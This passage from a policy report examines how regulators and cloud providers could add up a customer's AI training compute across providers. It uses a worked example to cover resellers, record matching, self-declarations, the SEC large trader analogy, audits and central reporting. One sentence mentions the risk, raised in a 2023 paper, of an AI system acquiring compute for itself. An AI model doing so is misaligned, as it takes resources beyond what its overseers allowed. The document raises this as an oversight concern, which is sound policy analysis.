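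Adding up several shares can reduce the percentage error. If each provider is typically off by 30 percent and their errors are unrelated, some cancel out, and the typical error in Larkfield's total is about 18 percent. Errors don't cancel if they have a common cause, such as a default utilization that is too high for everyone. The central default makes providers' figures consistent, but any mistake in it skews them all in the same direction, so whoever sets it should check it regularly against measured jobs.

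### Different chips and number formats

Larkfield's providers all rent out the same chip, which is unrealistic. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so chip-hours for each model must be multiplied by that model's peak speed before they can be added together.

The Commission's annex allows a developer with mixed hardware to use an average peak, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This works only if the chips all ran for the same time. Suppose a customer rents 2,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 60 days, and another 2,000 with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ for 10 days, all at 40 percent utilization. Calculating each type separately gives 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the average peak and the average rental of 35 days gives 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is 38 percent too high, because the faster chips ran for less time than the average assumes. The Commission therefore tells developers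 to split the calculation into periods in which the number of chips stays constant. Providers can more easily calculate each chip model separately and add the results.

Number formats are a bigger problem. AI chips can work on numbers stored in 16 bits, or in 8 bits with less precision. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate. The Commission counts operations in every format equally, so a job that uses 8-bit numbers can count as twice as many FLOP per hour on the same chip.

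Providers often don't know which format a customer uses. Suppose a customer rents only from A and C, on Larkfield's terms, and uses 16-bit numbers for a true total of 2.49 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If A uses the 16-bit peak but C mistakenly uses the 8-bit peak, C's share doubles and the total rises to 3.32 × 10²⁵, over the threshold. Chip makers add to the confusion by advertising an even higher peak that applies only when half of the values in certain calculations are zero.

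TPP mostly avoids the problem, since an H100 has the same TPP in 8-bit and 16-bit formats, but it measures only capacity. For total FLOP, a regulator could publish each chip's peak values and a default format, and let customers show that they used a different format. Defaulting to the 8-bit peak would be cautious, but it would overstate the compute of customers using 16-bit numbers unless the regulator also lowered the default utilization.

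### Work over a period and capacity at one moment

Larkfield's three shares of total FLOP would add up to the same amount if it had rented from A for 60 days, then from B, then from C, but its peak capacity would be lower. The peak is 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second when all three rentals run at once, and would be only A's 8 × 10¹⁸ if they ran one after another. Adding up the highest capacity in each provider's records gives 1.8 × 10¹⁹ in both cases, which is more than twice the true peak in the second. Capacity reports therefore need start and end dates.

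Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate both total FLOP and the rate of use, because a customer could train part of a model at one provider and then move it to another. No provider would see a large total, but each might notice a high rate. Provider A supplies Larkfield with about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP a day, which would pass the threshold in about 90 days if it continued. A 20-day rental at that considerable rate would use less than a quarter of the threshold.

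The counting period also matters for total FLOP. If a rule counts by calendar quarter and Larkfield's 60 days are split evenly between two quarters, Larkfield has 1.87 × 10²⁵ FLOP in each and stays under the threshold. A rolling period, such as any 90 consecutive days, would count all 60 days together. It requires daily or weekly figures, since monthly totals don't show when in the month the work was done.

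### When one provider resells another's chips

Providers rent capacity from one another, so two of them can hold records of the same chip-hour. Suppose C rents the 4,000 chips from a wholesaler, D, and then rents them to Larkfield. If D set up the machines and knows that they are for Larkfield, both C and D may report 0.83 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which raises the total to 4.56 × 10²⁵.

Larkfield is over the threshold either way, but double counting can make a customer below the threshold appear to exceed it. A company that rents only A's 8,000 chips uses 1.66 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If A rents 6,000 of those chips from D, and both A and D report them, the company's total appears to be 2.90 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

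A workable rule is that the provider that contracts with the end customer reports the use. The end customer is the company that decides what runs on the chips. In the example, C reports Larkfield's 5.8 million chip-hours, and D reports that it supplied 5.8 million chip-hours to C for resale. Whoever calculates Larkfield's total adds only C's figure. Under this rule, the firm most likely to know the customer reports the use, since a wholesaler may know only the reseller. The rule also keeps C, which may do no AI development, from looking like one of the largest AI developers in D's records.

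D's report is still useful as a check. Over any period, the chip-hours that C owns or rents from others must equal those it sells, uses itself or leaves idle. If D supplied 5.8 million chip-hours and C can account for only 3 million, somebody's use is missing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates audits of the capacity that cloud providers supply to customers as moderately effective and relatively invasive. It notes that nobody yet uses such audits to verify compliance with export controls.

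Leaving a reseller out is more dangerous than counting it twice, because a customer has no reason to complain about a total that is too low. Suppose B is also a reseller, and B and its wholesaler each assume that the other will report. Larkfield's total then falls to 2.49 × 10²⁵, and Larkfield drops out of the higher tier. One named firm should therefore have the duty to report. If the reseller is abroad and outside the regulator's power, the duty could move to the nearest supplier that the regulator can reach, which would have to get the end customer's name through its contract.

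The rule has to cover a few less obvious cases:

- A provider may also develop AI, as Google does. Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't escape oversight by describing its use as internal, so the provider should report its own AI division as a customer.
- A customer may let another company use part of its capacity. It then becomes a provider for that part and should report the other company. Until it does, the chip-hours should stay in its own total, or it could shrink that total by pointing to a partner that nobody can identify.
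- A company may send requests to a finished model that someone else runs. Heim and colleagues do not treat such a service as providing compute, so the chip-hours belong to whoever runs the model.

Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates who owns the world's AI chips and avoids double counting by starting with total sales and dividing the chips among their owners. But it attributes the chips that Google and Amazon design to those two companies, regardless of who rents them. A regulator could use ownership figures to check whether providers' reports are plausible as a whole, but not to work out one customer's use.

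### Deciding which records belong together

Even if the units are right and each chip-hour appears once, Larkfield may be "Larkfield AI Ltd" at A, "LF Research Inc." at B and "Larkfield A.I. Limited" at C. Exact matching links two records only if a chosen field is identical in both. If software first removes punctuation and treats "Ltd" and "Limited" as the same word, it can link A's record with C's, but it can't link either with B's. Near matching of names, which the CMA used to find multi-cloud customers, would also miss B's record, because the name there has little in common with the other two.

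Probabilistic matching combines evidence from several fields. In the version that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969, each field's weight depends on how often the field agrees when two records belong to the same customer and how often it agrees when they don't. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 pairs of records at different providers belongs to the same customer, and that the fields agree at the following rates (all numbers are invented).

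| Field | Agrees for the same customer | Agrees for different customers | Effect of agreement on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar name | 90% | 0.5% | × 180 |
| Same email domain | 70% | 0.01% | × 7,000 |
| Same bank account | 30% | 0.001% | × 30,000 |

If two records have similar names and nothing else is known, the odds that they match rise from 1 in 10,000 to 180 in 10,000, which is still less than a 2 percent chance. If they also share an email domain, the odds rise to 126 to 1, or about a 99 percent chance. A's record would match C's in this way.

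A's record and B's have different names, which divides the odds that they belong to the same customer by about 10. If they share an email domain, the probability of a match is only about 7 percent. A shared bank account then raises it to more than 99.9 percent. Combining fields can therefore find a match that comparing names would miss.

Multiplying the weights assumes that the fields are independent, and often they aren't. Companies that share an office may also share a telephone number but be otherwise unrelated. A shared address can be nearly useless as evidence, since hundreds of thousands of US companies are registered at one agent's office in Delaware.

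Providers have enough data to compare. Heim and colleagues list names, email addresses, identity documents, bank details, tax numbers and the IP addresses users log in from. Much of this data comes from the customer, however. A customer that wants to stay hidden can open a new bank account and register a new domain, so matching works best on companies that have no reason to avoid it.

The same problem arises inside each provider. Larkfield could split its 8,000 chips at A among four accounts under different names. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim make each provider responsible for spotting one company behind several accounts, and suggest that providers probably already do this to enforce their terms of service. A provider has the advantage that it can compare complete records without sending them to anyone.

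### Company identifiers

A shared identifier would make much of this guesswork unnecessary. The best international candidate is the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that belongs to one company or other legal body. Financial regulators introduced it after struggling during the 2008 crisis to add up what one failing bank owed to many others. If all three providers had recorded Larkfield AI Ltd's LEI, a computer could add up the shares without comparing names, much as commodity market regulators do with trader identification numbers.

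An LEI identifies a single legal entity, not a group, so LF Research Inc. would have its own code even if Larkfield owned it outright. Public LEI records usually list a parent company that includes the entity in its accounts. This helps identify the owner of an ordinary subsidiary, but not of a shell company left out of its owner's accounts. Many companies outside finance have no LEI. A regulator could require one from any customer that rents more than, say, 1,000 AI chips, and getting one would cost little compared with the rental.

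Tax numbers are more widespread, but each country issues its own, and a group may have dozens. The US tax authority lets certain businesses check whether a name and a tax number belong together. Lessard, Blackburn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distance from the Truth* that a match doesn't show who owns the company or whether the person presenting the number may act for it. Their white paper comes from a company that sells identity checks, but the limitation is real. A cloud company also may not be eligible to use the service, which is meant for businesses that make reportable payments, because it mostly receives money from its customers.

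### Who owns the customer

Beneficial ownership data identify the people who ultimately own or control a company, so they could connect LF Research Inc. to Larkfield when every other field differs. The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was supposed to give the government such data for most small companies, through a database at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

FinCEN has since exempted nearly all of those companies. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced a final rule on August 11 that permanently frees US companies and US persons from reporting. FinCEN also said it would delete what US persons had already filed. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, some companies formed abroad still have to report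 if they have registered to do business in a US state, but they report only their foreign owners.

The exemption may not last. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27, 2026, arguing that FinCEN had exceeded its authority, and asked the court to stop it from deleting data. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says the exemptions remain in place for now and that it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun the deletion.

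Compute providers lose little directly, because they never had access to the database. The law opened it mainly to government agencies, and to banks that had a customer's consent. But any US agency that hoped to add up a customer's compute itself loses a source of ownership information. If Larkfield's American founders set up LF Research Inc. in Delaware, the agency can no longer expect to find them in the database. It would need its own rule requiring large compute customers to disclose their owners.

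Private research can fill part of the gap. Specialized services search corporate filings for links between companies, and Avellar and Grunewald consider such customer checks moderately effective at finding concealed owners. They think the checks are suitable for screening customers before a sale, but not for continuous monitoring. A check before the sale is not enough for a total that runs over months, since Larkfield could buy another developer halfway through the period.

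Even with perfect ownership data, a policy must still define how closely two companies must be connected to count as one customer. A threshold of more than 50 percent of the votes would group ordinary subsidiaries with their parents, but it would also combine two independent start-ups if the same investment fund held a majority of each. A joint venture owned half by Larkfield and half by a rival would belong to neither. The rule could make exceptions for passive investors and count a joint venture's compute toward both parents, provided that nobody adds the two parents' totals together.

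### What matching errors do to the total

A missed match leaves the entire unlinked share out of the customer's total. Whether that matters depends on which share is left out. The totals below are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Records linked | Larkfield's apparent total | Over 2.5? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3.73 | Yes |
| A and B; C missed | 2.90 | Yes |
| A and C; B missed | 2.49 | No |
| B and C; A missed | 2.07 | No |

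Losing B's record would hide Larkfield completely, though losing C's would do no harm here. B's record is one of the two whose loss matters, and it is also the most likely to be lost because it is under an unrelated name.

False matches make totals too high. Suppose two unrelated companies, Northmere Systems Inc. and Northmere Systems LLC, use 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at different providers. Linking them produces a single customer with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and both companies face checks that should apply to neither. They will notice and object, whereas a customer that benefits from a missed match will not, so the errors that remain in the records will tend to make totals too low.

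Even a low error rate produces many false matches in large sets of records. Three providers with 2,000 customers each have 12 million possible pairs between them. If the software wrongly links 1 pair in 100,000, it produces 120 false matches. If 300 of the pairs are real and it finds 90 percent of them, or 270, then almost a third of its 390 matches are wrong. Comparing only the 100 largest customers at each provider leaves 30,000 pairs and an expected 0.3 false matches, but a customer can then hide small shares of its compute, as it can under any reporting floor.

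People reviewing doubtful links should start with those that could change a customer's tier. A 7 percent chance that LF Research Inc. belongs to Larkfield is too low to link the records automatically. But the link would raise Larkfield's total from 2.49 to 3.73 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it is worth a phone call. Reviewers can leave an equally doubtful link between two customers with 0.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP each until later.

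## Asking the customer to declare its total

Many of these matching problems disappear if the customer adds up its own compute, because a company knows which accounts, subsidiaries and data centers are its own. It also has logs of its chips' utilization, so it doesn't have to assume a figure. However, the customer may also have the most to gain from misreporting the total.

### What the customer declares

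Whoever drafts the rule must first decide how precise the declared total should be. Larkfield AI, which used 3.73 × 10²⁵ FLOP against a threshold of 2.5 × 10²⁵, could declare that number, a band such as "2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵", or just "above". "Above" or "below" is enough for a provider that only has to choose a due diligence tier. An exact total is mainly useful to someone who can check it against other records. A band allows for honest error, since a company unsure whether it used 3.4 or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP can still name the right one. The rule can require a customer near the boundary between two bands to declare the higher one.

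The statement should cover all the compute the customer's corporate group used in a stated period, such as any 90 consecutive days. That includes compute rented directly or through resellers, as well as the group's own machines. Asking about expected use in the next period also helps, because a provider can then finish its checks before the work begins. An honest forecast can turn out wrong, so the penalty should apply only to what the customer knew when it signed, including its existing contracts.

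The declaration should be signed by a senior officer who can see the whole group's bills, because an engineer at one subsidiary could truthfully declare a small total without knowing about the others. One certification in US securities forms begins "After due inquiry and to the best of my knowledge and belief", so an officer can't truthfully sign it without checking first. Requiring a named signatory also helps with the risk that an AI system might try to acquire compute for itself, which *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* raised in 2023.

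Statements go out of date. Under a 2017 text of the export rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR Sections*, an exporter had to use a customer's signed end-use statement within six months, and could support further license applications with it for one year after the first. A year is too long for compute, since Larkfield went from nothing to one and a half times the threshold in 60 days. Quarterly renewal would be more sensible, with an early update if the customer:

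- signs a contract that will move it into a higher band,
- starts up a cluster of its own,
- buys or merges with another AI developer, or
- finds a mistake in an earlier statement.

The customer should keep its contracts, invoices, utilization logs and list of group companies, along with the calculation. For its own data centers, it should also keep chip inventories and electricity bills. US export rules already require firms to keep records for five years, which would be a reasonable period here.

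A customer that lies to a provider has probably broken its contract, and the provider can suspend service. Heavier penalties require a law. Compute Law Blog gives the maximum civil penalty under US export controls as $374,474 per violation, but the statute also allows twice the value of the transaction if that is more. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Larkfield's rentals cost about $52 million, so the fixed amount is less than 1 percent of the bill, while twice the value is about $104 million. Knowingly lying to a US federal agency is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, which is a good reason to have customers file with the regulator as well as with their providers.

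### When a provider may rely on the answer

A provider can't verify a customer's total, but US export controls offer a workable standard for how much checking it should do. Under them, as described earlier, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* has firms act on this by looking for red flags, meaning anything abnormal that suggests an improper user, use or destination. A firm that finds none can take the customer's word. Otherwise it has to inquire, and it should hold the transaction or go to the agency if the inquiry doesn't settle the matter.

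Similar limits apply to banks, which, like cloud providers, supply a service and see only part of what the customer does. According to the law firm MassPoint, a bank may not rely unreasonably on a customer's assurance that it complies with export rules, for instance when the bank has reason to know that the assurance is false. Davis Polk, another law firm, says the authorities can treat a bank as having knowledge if it finances a deal despite red flags.

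The guidance also forbids self-blinding, which means cutting off information to avoid learning something inconvenient. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a firm that instructs its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips. Sales staff matter even more for compute totals, because a customer bargaining over price may well mention what it already rents from a competitor. The sales team can therefore know about contracts that the compliance team does not. Telling salespeople to keep such remarks out of their notes would be a form of self-blinding.

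For a declared total, the warning signs might include the following:

- The provider's own records show more use than the customer declared for all providers together.
- The customer has announced contracts elsewhere that don't fit its declaration.
- Its use drops just before a warning level and recovers when a new counting period starts.
- Very large files arrive at the start of a job and leave at the end, which could mean that the customer is training a model partly at another site.
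- Its use is out of proportion to its business. Avellar and Grunewald mention a biological research lab that consumes an unusual amount of compute.

Only the first of these directly contradicts the declaration. The large files could be backups, and the lab could have won a grant. The provider should therefore be required to ask the customer to explain, and to treat the customer as over the threshold until it gets a satisfactory answer. This would delay an honest customer but not cut off its service.

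### The SEC's large trader rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a similar problem with stock traders, because a big investor can trade through several brokers, none of which sees all of its trades. The SEC's *Large Trader Reporting* (2011) introduced Rule 13h-1, which makes the trader add up its own trades. A large trader is a person or firm whose trades in US-listed stocks and options reach 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a calendar month.

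The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015) prevents traders from keeping their totals down in several ways. A trader must add purchases to sales, so buying $12 million of shares and selling $12 million on the same day counts as $24 million. The trader must also include trading by companies it controls, and the rule presumes control at 25 percent of the votes. A trader may not split accounts to avoid registering. A parent company can register for its whole group, so its subsidiaries don't have to file separately.

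A trader that reaches one of these levels must "promptly" file a form with the SEC. The SEC then issues an identification number, which the trader must give to every broker it uses, along with a list of the accounts the number covers. Moomoo, an online broker, tells its customers to obtain and report the number within 10 days of reaching a level. The trader files again within 45 days of the end of each year, and promptly after any quarter in which the form became inaccurate. If its trading stays below the levels for a full calendar year, it can go inactive.

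The trader never has to tell its brokers how much it trades elsewhere. It declares only that its trading is above the level, which it does by registering. Each broker records the trader's number with each trade it handles for the trader, has the records ready by the next morning and sends them to the SEC on request. The SEC can then use the number to add up the trader's trades across brokers without comparing names.

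Brokers also have to watch for traders who should have registered. A trader is an "unidentified large trader" if the broker knows, or has reason to know, that it is over the level and has not complied. A broker need only consider trades made through itself when judging whether it has reason to know. It is protected if it has no actual knowledge and has reasonable procedures to spot such customers, record them as unidentified and tell them about the rule. Some brokers go further, such as Moomoo, which gives the account a placeholder number and may stop the customer from opening new positions if they don't provide a real number within 14 days.

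These checks can miss a trader who does $12 million a day through each of two brokers. The trader's total is over the level, but neither broker has any duty to notice. If the trader doesn't register, the SEC has to find it by other means.

Evidence on compliance is mixed. *Large Trader Reporting*, from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists firms' failures to include large trader numbers in trading data they sent to regulators. It recommends that firms ask new institutional customers for their number when they open an account. An SEC staff alert, summarized in InnReg's *4 Takeaways From the SEC's Risk Alert On Large Traders*, dealt with investment advisers who did not know they were large traders until a broker told them. Databento, a market data company, says enforcement has been tougher since September 2024, with charges against several institutions. The rule is still in operation, and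 Daniel (2026) reminded customers of the broker Schwab about it in August in *The Large Trader Rule*.

Most of these failures look like ignorance or poor record-keeping. That is encouraging for a compute scheme, because there are few large AI developers and a regulator could contact them directly. But such findings are less likely to include traders who hide deliberately, and they don't show how many large traders never register.

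### A compute registration number

The large trader rule translates fairly directly. In the version below, the compute figures are only illustrations.

| Step | Large trader rule | Compute version |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds up | The trader, across all brokers and controlled companies | The customer, across all providers, its own data centers and controlled companies |
| Level for registering | $20 million or 2 million shares a day; $200 million or 20 million shares a month | 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in any 90 days, half the threshold for the higher tier |
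| Deadline | "Promptly"; Moomoo tells its customers 10 days | 10 days |
| Use of the number | Trader gives it to every broker, with the accounts it covers | Customer gives it to every provider, with the accounts it covers |
| Renewal | Yearly, with updates after any quarter that made the form inaccurate | Quarterly, with early updates |
| Unregistered customers | Broker records them as unidentified and informs them | Provider does the same, and supplies no extra capacity after 14 days |

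Registration should start below the threshold so that customers register before the duties apply. Larkfield would reach 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP on day 21 and have to register by day 31, ten days before it passed the threshold. If Larkfield failed to register, the provider with the largest share would eventually notice, because the compute it supplied would also pass the registration level. If Larkfield had spread the same total evenly over four providers, each would have supplied about 0.93 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the registration level, and none would have noticed.

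A number also makes most record matching unnecessary for customers that register. "LF Research Inc." and "Larkfield AI Ltd" would have the same number because the rule would require their group to list both.

The analogy fails for a customer's own data centers. Trades covered by the SEC's rule go through a broker, who keeps an independent record. When a developer runs its own chips, no outside provider bills it for them, and its declaration may be the only record of how they were used. This makes the declaration more useful, because providers' records would not include that compute, but also harder to check. A regulator would have to rely on chip purchases, electricity bills and site visits.

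### The January 2026 certifications

US export controls already use declarations about who will have access to AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to ship Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from the United States to China or Macau. To qualify, the exporter must supply a set of certifications, and the chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

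Several certifications concern the buyer's own customers. The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's procedures for checking who gets remote access and pass it to the agency. It must also list any intended remote users located or headquartered in eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and confirm that no military user or other prohibited party will get access. If the buyer rents the chips out, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't transfer models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.

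In the remaining certifications, the exporter describes the buyer's physical security and shows that the sale won't delay US orders. It must also show that the computing capacity of the product shipped to China and Macau is at most half of what US customers have received. If US customers have received 200,000 H200s, for example, the limit is 100,000.

Remote users give their information to the data center, which passes it to the exporter, which passes it to the agency. A false answer from a user can therefore reach the agency under the signature of someone who believed it. The agency says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts, by whatever methods it chooses. The rule also requires a US laboratory with no stake in the sale to test a sample of chips from every shipment. It requires no comparable outside test of the list of remote users, probably because a laboratory can't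 measure who will log in to a chip next year.

None of the certifications covers how much compute a remote user will get or how much it rents elsewhere. The rule shows that an agency can require detailed declarations about cloud customers as a condition of a sale. To produce a total, the agency would also have to ask each listed user for its total compute across all providers.

Opinions differ on the burden of applying. The agency expected about 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 extra hours on the application form in total, or about 17 minutes per application. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), warned of the fact-gathering involved and expected licenses for exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply". Declaring total compute should be easier, because the customer would be declaring facts about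 itself and would already have the bills.

### What a total tells a provider about its rivals

If Larkfield declares 3.73 × 10²⁵ FLOP to provider A, which supplied 1.66 × 10²⁵, A can calculate that others supplied 2.07 × 10²⁵. If A knows that Larkfield has only one other supplier, it then knows exactly how much that rival sold to a major customer. A could use quarterly declarations to track whether it was winning or losing the customer's business, which could also raise problems under competition law.

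A customer reveals less about its other providers if it declares a band instead of an exact total. If Larkfield declares between 2.5 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, A learns only that others supplied between 0.84 and 3.34 × 10²⁵. If it declares "above", A learns only the lower limit of 0.84 × 10²⁵. But even a one-word answer can reveal a lot. A provider that has supplied 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a customer declaring "below" knows that the other providers together have supplied less than 0.1 × 10²⁵.

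The timing of an answer can also reveal how much compute other providers have supplied. Suppose Larkfield has to tell its providers the moment it passes 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which happens early on day 41. By then A has supplied 1.11 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it can work out that the others have supplied 1.39 × 10²⁵, as precisely as if Larkfield had declared its exact total. Larkfield can avoid revealing this by updating its answer on fixed dates, or when it expects to pass the threshold within the next two months.

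Filing the exact total with the regulator is better still, because providers would then receive only a registration number and its tier. They would still learn which side of the threshold the customer is on, which is unavoidable in any scheme where providers apply the tiers.

### Audits and the gain from lying

Attestations take little effort to administer because nobody has to check most of them. For the same reason, they work worst on the customers that a rule most needs to catch. A dishonest developer can falsely declare a total below the threshold and avoid the extra checks that an honest one would accept. The usual remedy is to audit some customers at random and penalize false statements heavily enough to deter lying.

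Let *g* be what a customer gains by lying, *p* the probability that the regulator catches the lie, and *F* the penalty. A customer that cares only about its expected profit will tell the truth if *p* × *F* is greater than *g*. Suppose that staying out of the higher tier saves a developer $5 million in compliance costs and delay, and that an audit exposes a false total 80 percent of the time. If the regulator audits 5 percent of customers a year, *p* is 4 percent and the penalty has to exceed $125 million.

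| Customers audited each year | Chance of catching a lie | Penalty needed to outweigh a $5 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | $625 million |
| 5% | 4% | $125 million |
| 10% | 8% | $62.5 million |
| 25% | 20% | $25 million |

A fixed penalty of $374,474 is far too small for any row of the table. A penalty of about $104 million, twice the value of Larkfield's rentals, would be enough if the regulator audited a little over 6 percent of customers a year.

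Keeping records for five years lets each audit look back over that period, so a single lie can be caught in any of five annual draws. If the chance of catching it is 4 percent a year, the chance over five years is about 18 percent, and a penalty of about $27 million is enough to outweigh the gain from lying.

The regulator can also target its audits. With 200 registered customers and ten random audits a year, each customer has a 5 percent chance of being audited. If eight of the audits go to the 20 customers closest to the threshold, their chance rises to 40 percent, while the others' falls to about 1 percent. Some audits should stay random, because a customer that hides most of its compute will appear to be far below the threshold.

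These calculations fit an established company that wants to avoid costs much better than they fit a foreign military laboratory or a company barred from renting the chips. A barred company gains the compute itself by lying. If that compute is worth $52 million and the chance of discovery is 4 percent, the penalty would have to be $1.3 billion to offset the gain. A shell company with no assets can't pay even a small fine, and a regulator may be unable to collect from a company abroad. Personal liability for the officer who signs, or a deposit that the customer forfeits if it lies, would help in some of these cases but would do little to deter a company backed by a government.

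The 80 percent chance that an audit succeeds is also optimistic if the customer prepares for the audit. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, whom US prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included setting out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, to fool inspectors. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Falsifying a spreadsheet of chip-hours would be much easier than staging replica servers.

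Auditors should therefore start with evidence that the customer doesn't control. Bank records are a good choice, since rentals on this scale cost tens of millions of dollars and the payments should appear there. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US government accredit private auditors for export controls, because its own agency is short of staff, but no such system exists yet. Even a good auditor could miss a provider paid by a company outside the declared group, because the customer decides which companies to declare. To find that provider, the auditor would need usage records from the providers themselves.

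## Reporting to a regulator that adds up the shares

In central aggregation, the providers send their usage records to the regulator. A customer can no longer lower its total by leaving a provider out, and providers don't have to see each other's figures.

### Compute provisioning audits

The closest published design for AI compute is the compute provisioning audit, which Avellar and Grunewald proposed in 2026. Twice a year, each cloud provider would compile its bills and usage logs, convert chip-hours to FLOP and add up each customer's jobs. It would check the result against the chip-hours it had billed, then send the totals to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or an accredited auditor. BIS might let foreign cloud companies buy US chips only if they limit how much compute they supply to customers outside the United States, and the audits are meant to show whether they keep to that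 limit.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective, meaning that they give meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around them. They also rate the audits as relatively invasive because an auditor would need limited or remote access to a provider's systems, though not continuous access to its confidential operating data. Both ratings are their judgment, since nobody has tested the method. To limit the intrusion, they suggest covering only customers above a set number of chip-hours per quarter in high-risk countries.

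They also think the audits would probably need a platform where cloud providers share information, because a customer could evade a limit by splitting its work among them. Whether such a platform is needed depends on who receives the reports. If every provider reports to BIS, BIS can add up the shares itself. But if Larkfield AI's three providers each report to a different auditor, no auditor sees more than provider A's 1.66 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and all three conclude that Larkfield is below the 2.5 × 10²⁵ threshold.

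Two reports a year are too few for a rule that imposes duties at a threshold. If Larkfield's 60-day rental begins on January 1, its total passes the threshold on February 10 and the rental ends on March 1. BIS would get the figures after June 30, at least 140 days after Larkfield passed the threshold. That report could support a penalty, but it would come too late for any check a provider should make while the work is running.

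### What providers report, and how often

The provider that contracts with the end customer should file the report, for the reasons given earlier about resellers. The report needs only a few fields.

| Field | What the regulator uses it for |
|---|---|
| Customer's legal name, registration number and parent company | Matching records from different providers |
| Chip model, number of chips, start and end dates | Converting to FLOP and calculating peak capacity |
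| Chip-hours for each day | Adding up any 90 consecutive days |
| Measured utilization, if the provider has it | Replacing the default utilization |
| Chip-hours bought from or sold to other providers | Avoiding double counting |
| Capacity the customer has contracted for but not yet used | Forecasting when it will pass the threshold |

Providers should collect more than this, but they can keep the rest in their own records. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim list directors, board members, and the owners' birth dates and home addresses among the details a provider might record. A regulator needs these details only when it can't tell whether two records belong to the same customer.

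Egan and Heim's scheme would send the government less data than central aggregation does. Providers would report only customers that match a "high-risk" profile, and would share information with one another to catch evasion. This would protect ordinary customers' privacy, but a provider can't apply a profile that includes a customer's total compute across all providers, because it doesn't know that total.

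Monthly reports would work for Larkfield only if the regulator acted on a forecast. The first report would show 1.87 × 10²⁵ FLOP after 30 days, about three-quarters of the threshold. The second would show 3.73 × 10²⁵, but by then the rental would be over. With weekly reports, the regulator would see a total of 2.61 × 10²⁵ after day 42, with 18 days of the rental left.

Providers could also report large contracts as soon as they sign them. Egan and Heim point out that customers on this scale usually have to request chips in advance and negotiate with a sales team. If A, B and C each reported their contract with Larkfield, the regulator would know before any work began that Larkfield had reserved a total of 18,000 chips for 60 days. Assuming 40 percent utilization, it would forecast the full 3.73 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Customers cancel contracts and leave chips idle, so the regulator would still need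 monthly usage reports to correct its forecasts.

### From separate reports to a decision

For Larkfield, a monthly cycle could run like this:

1. By day 33, A, B and C report 5.8, 4.3 and 2.9 million chip-hours for the first 30 days.
2. The regulator links the three records. B knows its customer as LF Research Inc., but Larkfield's registration number covers that company too.
3. It converts the 13.0 million chip-hours to 1.87 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using one default utilization wherever a provider has no measurement.
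4. It sees from the contracts that Larkfield will pass the threshold on day 41.
5. It sends Larkfield the total and the list of companies it has grouped together, and allows a week for objections.
6. On day 40, the fixed date for that month's replies, it tells A, B and C that Larkfield belongs in the higher due diligence tier.

The providers receive only the tier, and the fixed date keeps the timing of the reply from revealing what their rivals supplied.

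A customer needs the right to object because a wrong link can put it over the threshold. Northmere Systems Inc. and Northmere Systems LLC, the unrelated companies in the earlier example, total 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the regulator mistakes them for one customer. Either company could correct the mistake after seeing only the other's name, so the regulator doesn't need to disclose the other's usage. Customers should also be able to challenge the number format the regulator assumed, or show that both a reseller and its wholesaler reported the same chip-hours. If an objection takes longer than a week to resolve, the regulator could apply the higher tier in the meantime. It should delay any step that would cut off the customer's service until the objection is resolved.

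Nobody will object to a total that is too low, but the regulator can find some of these errors by comparing its sum with the customer's own declaration. If Larkfield declares 3.73 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the regulator's sum is only 2.49 × 10²⁵, the regulator has probably missed B's record. Honest declarations therefore help the regulator find and fix weaknesses in its matching before a dishonest customer benefits from them.

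### Setting the reporting floor

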